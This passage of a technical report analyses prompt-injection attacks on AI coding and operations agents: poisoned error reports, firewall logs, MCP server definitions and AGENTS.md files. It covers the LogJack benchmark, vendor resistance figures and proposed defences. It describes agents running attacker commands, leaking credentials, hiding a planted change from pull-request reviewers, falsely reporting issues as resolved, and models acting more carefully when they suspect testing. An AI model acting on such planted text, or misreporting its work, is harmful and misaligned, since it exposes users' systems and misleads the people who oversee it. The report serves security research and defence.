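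Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would have handed the compiler a token for a debugging file, and could not have produced one for the billing file. This is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a better design could record who supplied it. A coding agent writes its command after reading the developer's request, the project's code and the error report together, and the finished command doesn't show which of them it came from. *Agentjacking* finds no mature equivalent of capabilities for agents. Willison and Bista's rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the content it reads, is a cruder way to get the same protection. Under that rule, the agent would lose shell access as soon as it opened the error queue, even if every error in the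 queue was genuine.

### The same attack through a firewall log

Tenet's attack on Sentry combined four conditions. Outsiders could write to the data source, the result looked authoritative, the developer's task encouraged the agent to act, and the agent had a tool that ran commands. A second demonstration helps show which of these conditions are specific to Sentry.

Tenet presented the attack in August at the security conference DEF CON, under the name Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a version that used Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers and can manage their domain settings. The attacker plants text in a request to a website that the firewall is sure to block, and the firewall records the request word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads the planted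 text and changes the domain settings so that the company's domain points to the attacker. It then reports the issue as resolved.

| Condition | Sentry | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can write to the source | Anyone can send an event with the public DSN | Anyone can send a web request, and the log keeps it even if the firewall blocks it |
| The result looks authoritative | The text imitates Sentry's advice | The text appears in a security record |
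| The task invites action | Fix the unresolved issues | Review a blocked event |
| The agent has a tool that can do the harm | A shell | Access to the domain settings |

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, on the set-up Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

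A third version of the attack used Datadog, another monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys, each of which would let an outsider plant a false alert. This time, when an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

All of these results come from Tenet, but other groups have achieved command execution from different starting points. *Agentjacking* describes a test by the security company Backslash in which hidden text on a web page led Cursor to run shell commands that sent the user's keys to a remote server. NVIDIA also showed that untrusted data planted where developers would come across it could lead to code execution on their machines.

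### Removing one condition at a time

A service that collects browser errors has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, so it can't be closed to everyone except staff, which would limit the attack to them and anyone who takes over a staff account. A company could instead connect its agent only to errors from its own servers, and Sentry already recommends separate projects, with separate DSNs, for an application's browser code and server code. Leaving out browser errors would help, but server errors often quote what a visitor typed, such as a name that the database rejected. An attacker could therefore plant text by causing an error, without needing a DSN. The Cloudflare attack worked this way, as the attacker wrote to the log only by sending a request that the firewall refused.

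Changing how the result looks is easier, but it removes less of the risk. If Sentry's server clearly separated the sender's text from its own, an agent might follow planted instructions less often. It could still follow them, as the failure of Tenet's warnings suggests, and an attacker can keep adjusting the wording. In one of Tenet's laboratory tests, an AI agent wrote the attack and tried it on a second agent. The first agent learned from each refusal what wording the second would accept, until the attack worked. An authoritative appearance therefore seems to raise the attack's success rate without being strictly required.

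A developer could also ask for a summary of the errors instead of a fix. If the agent keeps to that task, the worst immediate result is a misleading summary. But the agent still has all its tools, and the Cloudflare analyst's agent changed the domain settings when asked only for a review.

A summary can also pass the planted advice to a person or agent that will act on it. Tenet demonstrated this with Seer, Sentry's debugging tool. Seer read a fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then took the fix from Seer and ran the attacker's code. Separating the agent that read the report from the one with shell access didn't prevent the attack, because the second agent trusted the first one's output.

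Without a tool that runs commands, the agent can't run the attacker's package, however convincing the report is. An organisation controls this condition most directly, because it can remove the shell without changing Sentry or predicting what the model will do. But without a shell, the agent can no longer run tests, which is much of the reason for using a coding agent.

An agent can still do harm without a shell. The Cloudflare attack needed only permission to change domain settings. A coding agent that can only edit files could add the attacker's package to the project's list of dependencies. The package would then run the next time a developer or an automated build installed those dependencies, possibly long after the agent's session had ended.

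## When the untrusted content is a configuration or instruction file

Some project files, such as the list of dependencies, can cause programs to start, and the host gives others to the model as instructions. In the Sentry attack, the agent mistook a stranger's error report for advice, but an attacker's command in one of these files can run even when the agent and the host both work as designed.

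Planted content falls into three kinds, depending on what turns it into action.

| Kind of content | Example | What turns it into action |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A ticket, an error report, a comment in code | The model misreads it as an instruction |
| Instruction file | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | The host tells the model to follow it |
| Executable configuration | `.mcp.json`, which lists a project's MCP servers | The host runs the commands in it without consulting the model |

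Training a model to resist planted instructions helps less with instruction files than with data, because the model is supposed to follow instruction files. The training can't stop a command in executable configuration, which may run before the model receives any input.

### How a server definition becomes a command

If an MCP server runs on another company's computers, the host needs only its web address. Many servers, though, are small programs on the developer's own machine, and the host has to start them. The definition of a local server therefore includes a name, a command and the command's arguments. The host uses it as follows:

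1. When a session opens, the host reads the configuration file.
2. For each local server, it runs the command with the developer's permissions.
3. It asks the new program for its tools over the program's standard input and output, a type of connection that MCP calls stdio.
4. If the program doesn't answer as an MCP server should, the host reports an error.

The host checks whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it, so the error comes too late to stop the program from running. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* confirms this for the official MCP software kits, which run whatever command they receive and return an error afterwards.

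That is dangerous when an application lets outsiders supply the command. OX Security found more than 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, whose settings page accepts server definitions. Anyone could obtain a session token without logging in, submit a definition and take over the machine. In April 2026, OX reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it had run commands on six live platforms this way. Three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch.

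The larger numbers in that title are weaker evidence. Download counts are a poor measure of how many applications are open to attack, because an application that uses the kits but sets its commands in advance doesn't let a stranger choose them.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. It argued that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the kits. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic also told OX that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because changing the file "requires explicit user permission". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections.

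The point about permission is reasonable for a code editor that shows its user the change and waits for an answer. It doesn't fit LangFlow, where the stranger changes the configuration, or Windsurf, an AI code editor that OX tested. Windsurf's agent could write to its own MCP configuration file. In OX's test, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a website, which then served different content to Windsurf. That content led the agent to add a server to the file without showing the user the change, and the host ran the attacker's command. OX calls the attack zero-click, although the victim has to visit the site and copy the prompt.

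flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists several changes that OX proposed to the kits. One would block high-risk commands by default, but OX's own work suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Flowise, another platform OX tested, already permitted only certain commands, and OX got past the filter by passing its own command as an argument to a permitted one. OX also suggested a safer option, in which developers define complete commands in advance and users can only choose among them.

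### A pull request that runs before anyone reads it

A shared project can include server definitions alongside its code. In August, Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026) described the consequences for the maintainer of an open-source project.

The maintainer opens the project in Claude Code and accepts a prompt to trust the folder, which the tool requires before it will work. Months later, a stranger submits a bug fix as a pull request. To review it, the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code again. The branch contains a new `.mcp.json` that lists one server, named after a well-known testing tool. Claude Code runs the command listed for that server, which gives the attacker a shell on the maintainer's machine. This happens before the maintainer types anything to the agent, and it works even if they aren't logged in.

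An attacker can also change a server's command while keeping its name. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a test of this on a server the user had already approved. Claude Code ran the new command without asking again. Billieres traced this to Claude Code storing the server's name when it records an approval and never rechecking the command. Mindgard found that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also load changed configuration in a trusted folder without a new prompt. It reported the behaviour to all three vendors in February, and they closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability.

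In a fuller explanation to Breen, Anthropic said that trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into that folder, including other branches. The trust prompt is therefore not meant to protect against a malicious pull request.

Anthropic did fix a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-47751, in the Claude Code Action, a separate product that runs Claude Code on GitHub's build machines to work on pull requests and issues. Versions before 1.0.74 read `.mcp.json` from the pull request's own branch and enabled every server in it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*. A stranger could open a pull request with a malicious command in that file and wait for a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the Action. The command would then run on the build machine, where it could steal the project's keys and tokens. The fix restores the configuration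 files from the branch that the pull request would change (Debian, *CVE-2026-47751*).

The two decisions are consistent if the boundary is a person's choice to trust a folder. Nobody makes that choice on a build machine because, as Adversa AI points out, the trust dialog never appears there. But Breen's maintainer never made a choice about the stranger's branch either. The fix to the Action also shows that a tool can examine a stranger's code without using the stranger's configuration.

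### Files the model is supposed to obey

Instruction files describe how a coding agent should work on a project, for example how to run its tests. Codex, Cursor and other agents share the `AGENTS.md` format, while Claude Code has its own `CLAUDE.md`. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` when a folder has no `CLAUDE.md`. Hosts put these files among the model's standing instructions, so a warning to distrust outside data may not apply to them.

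In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious instruction file on a customer's machine. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The company traced the instruction to an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

Nobody knew how the customer's file had got there. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and set its name and contents. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but they don't treat a text file as a program. Forever demonstrates an attack that uses this route from start to finish, so a web download is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

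The researchers then tested the attacker's unchanged file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of their tests, most of which replaced the malicious package with a harmless program, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The file's length and its resemblance to dull engineering guidelines seem to matter, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

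Before starting the user's task, Codex added a server to its own settings. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that these settings apply to the whole machine, so every later session starts the attacker's server, whichever folder the user opens. Deleting the planted `AGENTS.md` wouldn't remove the server from those settings.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. The new file contained instructions to send the agent's traffic through what looked like a company gateway but was really a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time. Its requests included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

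Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so the share of employees who do this could be much smaller.

Instruction files can also come from a project's own dependencies. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library, built by the company's AI Red Team, that wrote an `AGENTS.md` when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave it out of the pull request's summary. OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency. OpenAI is right that such a library can already run code, but the planted file also led the agent to write the harmful change into the team's own program and hide it from reviewers.

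### What trusting a folder covers

The vendors treat most of this as the ordinary risk of trusting code. A developer who downloads a malicious change and runs the project's tests can give an attacker the same access with no agent involved. Anthropic expects teams to catch such changes in code review, and says that Microsoft's VS Code editor doesn't repeat its folder-trust prompt when a folder's contents change either. OpenAI's reviewer warned Mindgard about approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Prompts from several tools about the same change would make this worse.

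Forever partly agrees. It says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch in the Downloads case, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

Breen and Mindgard want approval to apply to exact content instead of a folder. When the user approves a project, the host would store a hash of each file that can make it run something. It would compute the hashes again at the start of every session. If any differed, the host would show the user what had changed and ask for approval again before running it.

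Their main argument is that approving a project as it stands today doesn't mean approving whatever anyone later adds to it. The maintainer in Breen's example wanted to read a stranger's code, not run it, and in an ordinary text editor, reading it wouldn't have run it. Mindgard adds that the people who can change a project also change, so an approval from January covers changes by a contractor who joins in July. It doubts that code review is enough, because a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a change to forty files, especially if they don't know that the word starts a program.

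Precedents from VS Code and Cursor support the researchers' position on server definitions. VS Code may not prompt users again about trusting a folder, but Mindgard quotes VS Code's documentation as requiring them to confirm trust when they add an MCP server or change its configuration. Cursor once tied approval to a server's name, as Claude Code does. After Check Point Research reported the problem in 2025, Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and released a fix within 13 days.

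OpenAI already applies the principle to hooks in Codex, which are commands that run at set points in a session. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex hashes each hook's definition and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Codex has no such check for a project's MCP servers, so Datadog could start a program through a server definition. These definitions rarely change once a project is running, so prompting users to review changes should cause little fatigue.

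A hash only detects changes to what it covers, though. Codex checks a hook's definition but not the script that the definition names. Mindgard would also hash such scripts, but a definition can fetch a package from npm, and the package's publisher can change it without touching the project. Datadog found another route in Claude Code that needed no hook or MCP server. Claude Code runs the version-control program Git when it starts, and a project's settings can tell it where to look for programs. Datadog used those settings to point it to a fake Git inside the project.

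People may also approve the second prompt as readily as the first. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (October 2026) covered attacks in which a local file opened in a coding assistant's built-in browser could read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing workspace trust, though Anthropic accepted a report Noma Security filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever said that users always accept the trust prompt because they can't use the assistant otherwise. Breen concedes that some would click through a repeated prompt too. But that prompt would at least name the changed file, which gives a careful user something specific to check.

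### One repository, several sources

An organisation may list "our repository" as a single internal source in its review. Its parts can have very different authors.

| Part of the project | Who may be able to write it |
|---|---|
| Code and comments on the main branch | Staff, and outsiders whose changes the team has accepted |
| Branches from open pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account |
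| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the branch, or a dependency that writes files |
| Server definitions and hooks | Anyone who can change the branch, or the agent itself if it can edit them |
| Installed packages | Their publishers |

A reviewer therefore has to ask who can write each part, and whether the host will run it, treat it as instructions or only show it to the model. The answers apply only to the version of the project that was reviewed, which is one reason to repeat the review after a change. For example, switching to a stranger's branch can replace the instruction files and server definitions while the folder's name and permissions stay the same.

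In July, the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could execute code through an agent even when the agent was being used to check an untrusted codebase for danger. Breen advises people to read any agent configuration in a pull request before they switch to its branch. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, so that an attacker can steal little if the reviewer misses a malicious file.

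Attackers already exploit trust in project folders. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, after which VS Code ran the attackers' code. It also cites three malicious npm packages that added start-up hooks for Claude Code. Those hooks ran each time a developer reopened an affected project, even if the developer had trusted the project before the packages arrived.

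## How often agents act on planted text

A host may run a command from a configuration file before the model reads anything, but with tickets, error reports and logs, the outcome depends on what the model does with the text. Researchers can measure this by planting instructions and counting how often agents follow them. Published rates range from 0% to more than 80%. The differences are partly due to the model, but also to what the user asked for, how much effort the attacker made and how each study defines success.

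### Planted repair steps in cloud logs

Cloud applications usually log the input that caused an error, so outsiders can plant text in the logs for a debugging agent to read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how eight models responded to commands planted this way.

The benchmark has 42 texts, stored in real Amazon Web Services resources and surrounded by realistic content. They include application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity and logs from short-lived functions. Ten are harmless controls. The other 32 contain a planted command, and six of those commands would run the attacker's own code on the machine. Others would widen an account's permissions or copy data out. Many look like routine repair steps and cite an invented company procedure.

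Each trial worked as follows:

1. The test program gave the model a short system prompt, three tools for reading logs and two for running commands.
2. The model read a log and decided what to do, over at most eight turns.
3. The program intercepted every command before it could run and compared it with a list of dangerous patterns.
4. The trial ended at the first dangerous command.

Shah ran each planted text five times under each of three prompts, so every model had 160 trials per prompt. The "active" prompt described an assistant that can run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added an instruction not to carry out any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told the model to carry out any fix it identified.

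These are the results for the active prompt. A verbatim match means that the model's first dangerous command was identical to the planted one.

| Model | Verbatim match | Any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Dangerous command on a harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
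| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Six of the eight models ran at least one of the commands that start an attacker's code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 29 of 30 trials. Neither Claude model did so under any prompt.

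Telling the model not to carry out fixes cut the verbatim rate to 30.0% for Llama, 1.9% for Gemini and below 1% for the other six. That instruction worked far better than the warnings about untrusted data that Tenet tried against its Sentry attack, possibly because it rules out an action, whereas Tenet's warnings left the model to judge which text to distrust. A host can enforce the same rule more firmly by withholding the tools that run commands, which would have reduced even Llama's rate to zero.

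The 0% for Sonnet is less certain than Shah's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3% suggests, because that interval treats all 160 trials as independent. Repeated trials of the same text tend to agree. For example, GPT-4o resisted one planted text in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. If repeats always agreed, Shah would have only 32 independent results per model, and the upper limit for Sonnet would be about 11%.

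Shah also ran the logs through prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 planted texts, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect tool results. The filters did flag the same commands once Shah removed the log format around them, so they can detect the attack but mostly miss it in the logs a debugging agent would read. Checking the agent's outgoing commands worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command has a recognisable form whatever led the model to write it.

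### Noticing an attack and acting anyway

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 115 of its 160 active trials, but it ran a dangerous command in 31. None of those commands matched the planted one, because the model had written them itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. The planted text probably had some influence on these commands, since the model ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs.

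Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and ran the rest of it, which changed a setting in a production system. A security team that counts warnings in an agent's output would have scored this as a success.

Agents also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. Llama did so in 44% of those trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, which was slightly more often than Claude did on logs with planted commands. Some of the harmless texts were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, and they included the repair steps, which an agent could repeat. Devstral's explanation for running a planted command was that the log documented the resolution, which suggests that a model can read a record of past repairs as a list of things to do. This is dangerous even when only staff can write to the log.

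The size of this effect is uncertain. Shah's program recognised dangerous commands by matching text patterns that nobody had validated, so it may have counted some reasonable repairs as dangerous. Still, part of the risk doesn't depend on an attacker, so closing a source to outsiders won't remove that part. Taking away the agent's command tools, or asking a person to approve each change, would help whether or not an attacker is involved.

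### Why Tenet's rate was so much higher

Tenet reported that its fake Sentry errors succeeded 85% of the time against coding assistants, including Claude Code. In LogJack, the two Claude models ran planted commands in 0% and 8.8% of trials. The studies differed in several ways.

| | LogJack | Tenet's Sentry attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A model in Shah's test program | Commercial coding assistants |
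| Task | Investigate a problem, with permission to fix it | Fix the unresolved issues |
| Planted text | The same 32 texts for every model | Text that imitated Sentry's own advice |
| Success | The first dangerous command matches the planted one | The agent acts on the fake error |

Shah's strict definition of success explains only a little of the gap. Even when any dangerous command counts as a success, the rates for the Claude models are 15.6% and 19.4%. The kind of command doesn't fully explain the gap either, because one of LogJack's texts also used a malicious npm package, and neither Claude model acted on it.

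The remaining possible explanations are the task, the disguise and the host. A coding assistant routinely installs packages, so running one to diagnose an error is ordinary work, while changing a production account's permissions is not. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Tenet's figure is probably the better guide to how a coding assistant behaves when a developer tells it to clear an error queue. LogJack is more useful for comparing models on the same texts, although its rates may overstate the damage in practice because real debugging agents often have fewer tools than Shah provided.

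*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026) attacked agents that rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that software reports about itself, to run IT infrastructure. According to a summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), crafted requests left misleading telemetry that led the agents to compromise their own clusters of machines. Cleaning the telemetry with a method that accounts for its structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

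Telemetry suits that kind of cleaning. Most of its fields hold numbers, times or fixed names, so a filter can treat a visitor's free text separately. Sentry events would probably be harder to clean, because their free text is often the error message that the agent needs to read.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in LogJack. Their developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests at release and include figures on its resistance to prompt injection. Many of these figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which an attack counts as successful if any of a set number of attempts works.

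*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July results for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older model, and its *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports tests on a browser agent. VentureBeat reports the coding results for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports those for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the June card.

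| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1, then repeated | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
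| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

Attack success depends on the setting as much as on the model. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it worked through a graphical interface. An organisation therefore needs the success rate for the setting in which it uses the model. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% on new scenarios of the same kind.

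Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so its products may be harder to attack than these results suggest.

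Smaller models can be less resistant to planted text than larger models released under the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% was close to its predecessor's 20.8%, but the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Companies tend to use smaller models for cheap, repetitive work, which could well include sorting tickets from strangers.

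The July comparison doesn't rank the GPT-6 series or Gemini 4. The differences within GPT-5.6 are a reason not to guess their rates from those of earlier models. OpenAI has also reported its results in less detail. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but no breakdown by setting and no rates for repeated attempts.

Tests will overstate a model's resistance to planted text if the model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

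### Building origin into the model

Training a model to ignore planted instructions still leaves it to work out from the wording and the markers which text it should obey.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the model's internal calculations. In their design, the application labels every token before the model reads it. The four labels mark the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input (with any other permitted content), and untrusted outside content.

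The labels act mainly on attention, the calculation that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. For a current token i and an earlier token j, the modified score is

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

The first part is the standard score, which depends only on the tokens' content. The model computes q_i and k_j, two lists of numbers, from the tokens, and d is the length of each list. The second part, B, depends only on the labels r_i and r_j. B starts at zero for most pairs of labels and at a large negative number, −δ, for pairs where the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted content, and training then adjusts it.

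The model turns scores into weights by taking their exponential, then scales the weights to add up to one. Subtracting δ from a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^(−δ) before scaling. If δ were 10, an untrusted token would keep about 1/22,000 of its original weight. Rewording the planted text can raise the first part of the score but can't change the label.

The researchers added this mechanism to four small open models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and trained them in two stages. The first stage used general tasks to teach the models to work with the labels. The second used 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of them with planted instructions, to teach the models to ignore untrusted text. On three test sets unlike the training data, attacks succeeded at most 0.05% of the time. Models given the same training without the mechanism resisted familiar attacks well, but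 up to 17.8% of the unfamiliar attacks succeeded. When the researchers switched off B in a trained model, attacks succeeded again, often at a higher rate than on the original model.

The result is impressive, but the labels in the training data were unrealistically precise. Zhang and colleagues inserted each planted instruction into text labelled as permitted, and labelled only the inserted words as untrusted. An application that fetches a support ticket can't tell where the planted words begin, so it would have to label the whole ticket untrusted, and the model would then ignore the customer's real complaint along with the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses useful and hostile content alike, and suggest finer labels as future work. Their main test of usefulness used general requests, so it doesn't show whether the model can still summarise a document it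 isn't supposed to obey.

Another approach tests where a proposed action came from, without changing the model. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent after a tool returns its result and asks the model for its next action again, with the same user request but a cleaned version of the outside text. If the action disappears, it probably depended on the outside text. The system then removes the instructions from that text, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue. In tests with three models on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of their tasks under attack. The method wrongly intervened in 2 to 5% of harmless cases.

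The replay can show what an action depends on more easily than it can show whether that dependence is a problem. For example, a developer who asks an agent to fix whatever is in the error queue wants the agent's actions to depend on the errors.

### When the attacker adapts

A fixed test measures how a model handles attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker sees which attempts fail and changes the next one. The strongest kind, a white-box attacker, also has the model's internal weights and can calculate which changes to the text would help the attack most.

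*Origin Is All You Need* includes two white-box attacks on its version of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time against the model with the new mechanism, compared with 0.03% or less for fixed attacks on unfamiliar data. Against the model with ordinary training, one of the white-box attacks succeeded 19.69% of the time, although fixed attacks on the two data sets involved had succeeded only 2.3% and 8.6% of the time. A defence that looks nearly as good as another against fixed attacks can therefore be more than ten times weaker against white-box attacks.

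Many published defences have never been put through such a test. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find effective wording, but that researchers still tested defences mostly against handwritten templates. They warn that this creates a false sense of security. LogJack has the same limitation, since Shah wrote all the planted texts by hand and never adjusted them to a model. Its 0% result for Sonnet 4.6 therefore covers only those 32 texts and doesn't show how the model would respond to text tailored to it.

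An attacker can adapt planted text to a model without access to its weights. Coding assistants are sold to the public, so an attacker can buy one and practise in private, as Tenet did when it set one agent to improve its attacks on another. The target would never see the failed attempts, and the first planted text to reach its error queue might be the attacker's five-hundredth draft. In that case, a system card's one-attempt success rate would be the wrong figure to use.

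### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt were independent, Opus 5's one-attempt success rate of 0.2% would give an attacker a 3% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. The low one-attempt rate would then offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying, but measured success rates for repeated attempts are lower than this calculation predicts.

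| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 50 attempts have failed, the scenario is probably a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between scenarios, the average chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)^n], where E means the average over scenarios. This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average p.

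The difference becomes large over many attempts. Suppose 6% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of 30, and none succeed in the others. The average success rate is then 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, as measured for Opus 5. After 100 attempts it would be only 3.3%, instead of 18%, and it would hardly rise further. This is just one pattern that fits the two measured rates, but it shows that a system card's rates for one and 15 attempts aren't enough to determine what happens after 1,000.

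It would also change what an organisation should do. In this example, nearly all the risk comes from a few weak scenarios. If a company's error queue is one of them, each attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding, which is 30 times the published average.

Attempts are also not independent if an attacker learns from each failure. Each new attempt then has a better chance of succeeding, so the true risk may rise faster than the formula predicts.

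Tenet found 2,388 organisations that would accept a fake Sentry event. If each had one agent that read the event, and the average success rate were 0.2%, an attacker could expect about five successes. This average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the chance of any success does. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at one or more organisations. If all the agents used the same model and responded alike, the attack would have a 0.2% chance of working at every organisation and would otherwise work at none. GPT-4o's all-or-nothing responses to individual texts in LogJack suggest that identical agents behave more like the second case.

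The meaning of a rate also depends on what it counts. The 0.41% for coding attacks on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. That is very low if it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. But if it is the share of all attempts that worked, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Can a resistant model replace source review?

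The case for relying on the model to resist planted text has become much stronger this year. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 the company's least prompt-injectable model yet and found this more exciting than its other scores. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* includes a longer version of the statement, which adds that the attack success rate falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model with detection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode. If that holds in real use, reviewing every data source might take more effort than the attacks it prevents would justify.

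This conclusion is reasonable for some agents. An assistant that only summarises tickets can do limited harm, and if attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, its owner may have better uses for a security team's time. Schneier also accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

The argument is weaker for an agent with a shell or access to production systems, where one successful attack may expose every credential on the machine. The published rates are averages over scenarios that the developer chose, so an organisation can't tell from them whether its own error queue is an easy target. To find out, it would have to test its own agent on its own sources. It would first need to list those sources and who can write to them, which is already a large part of a source review.

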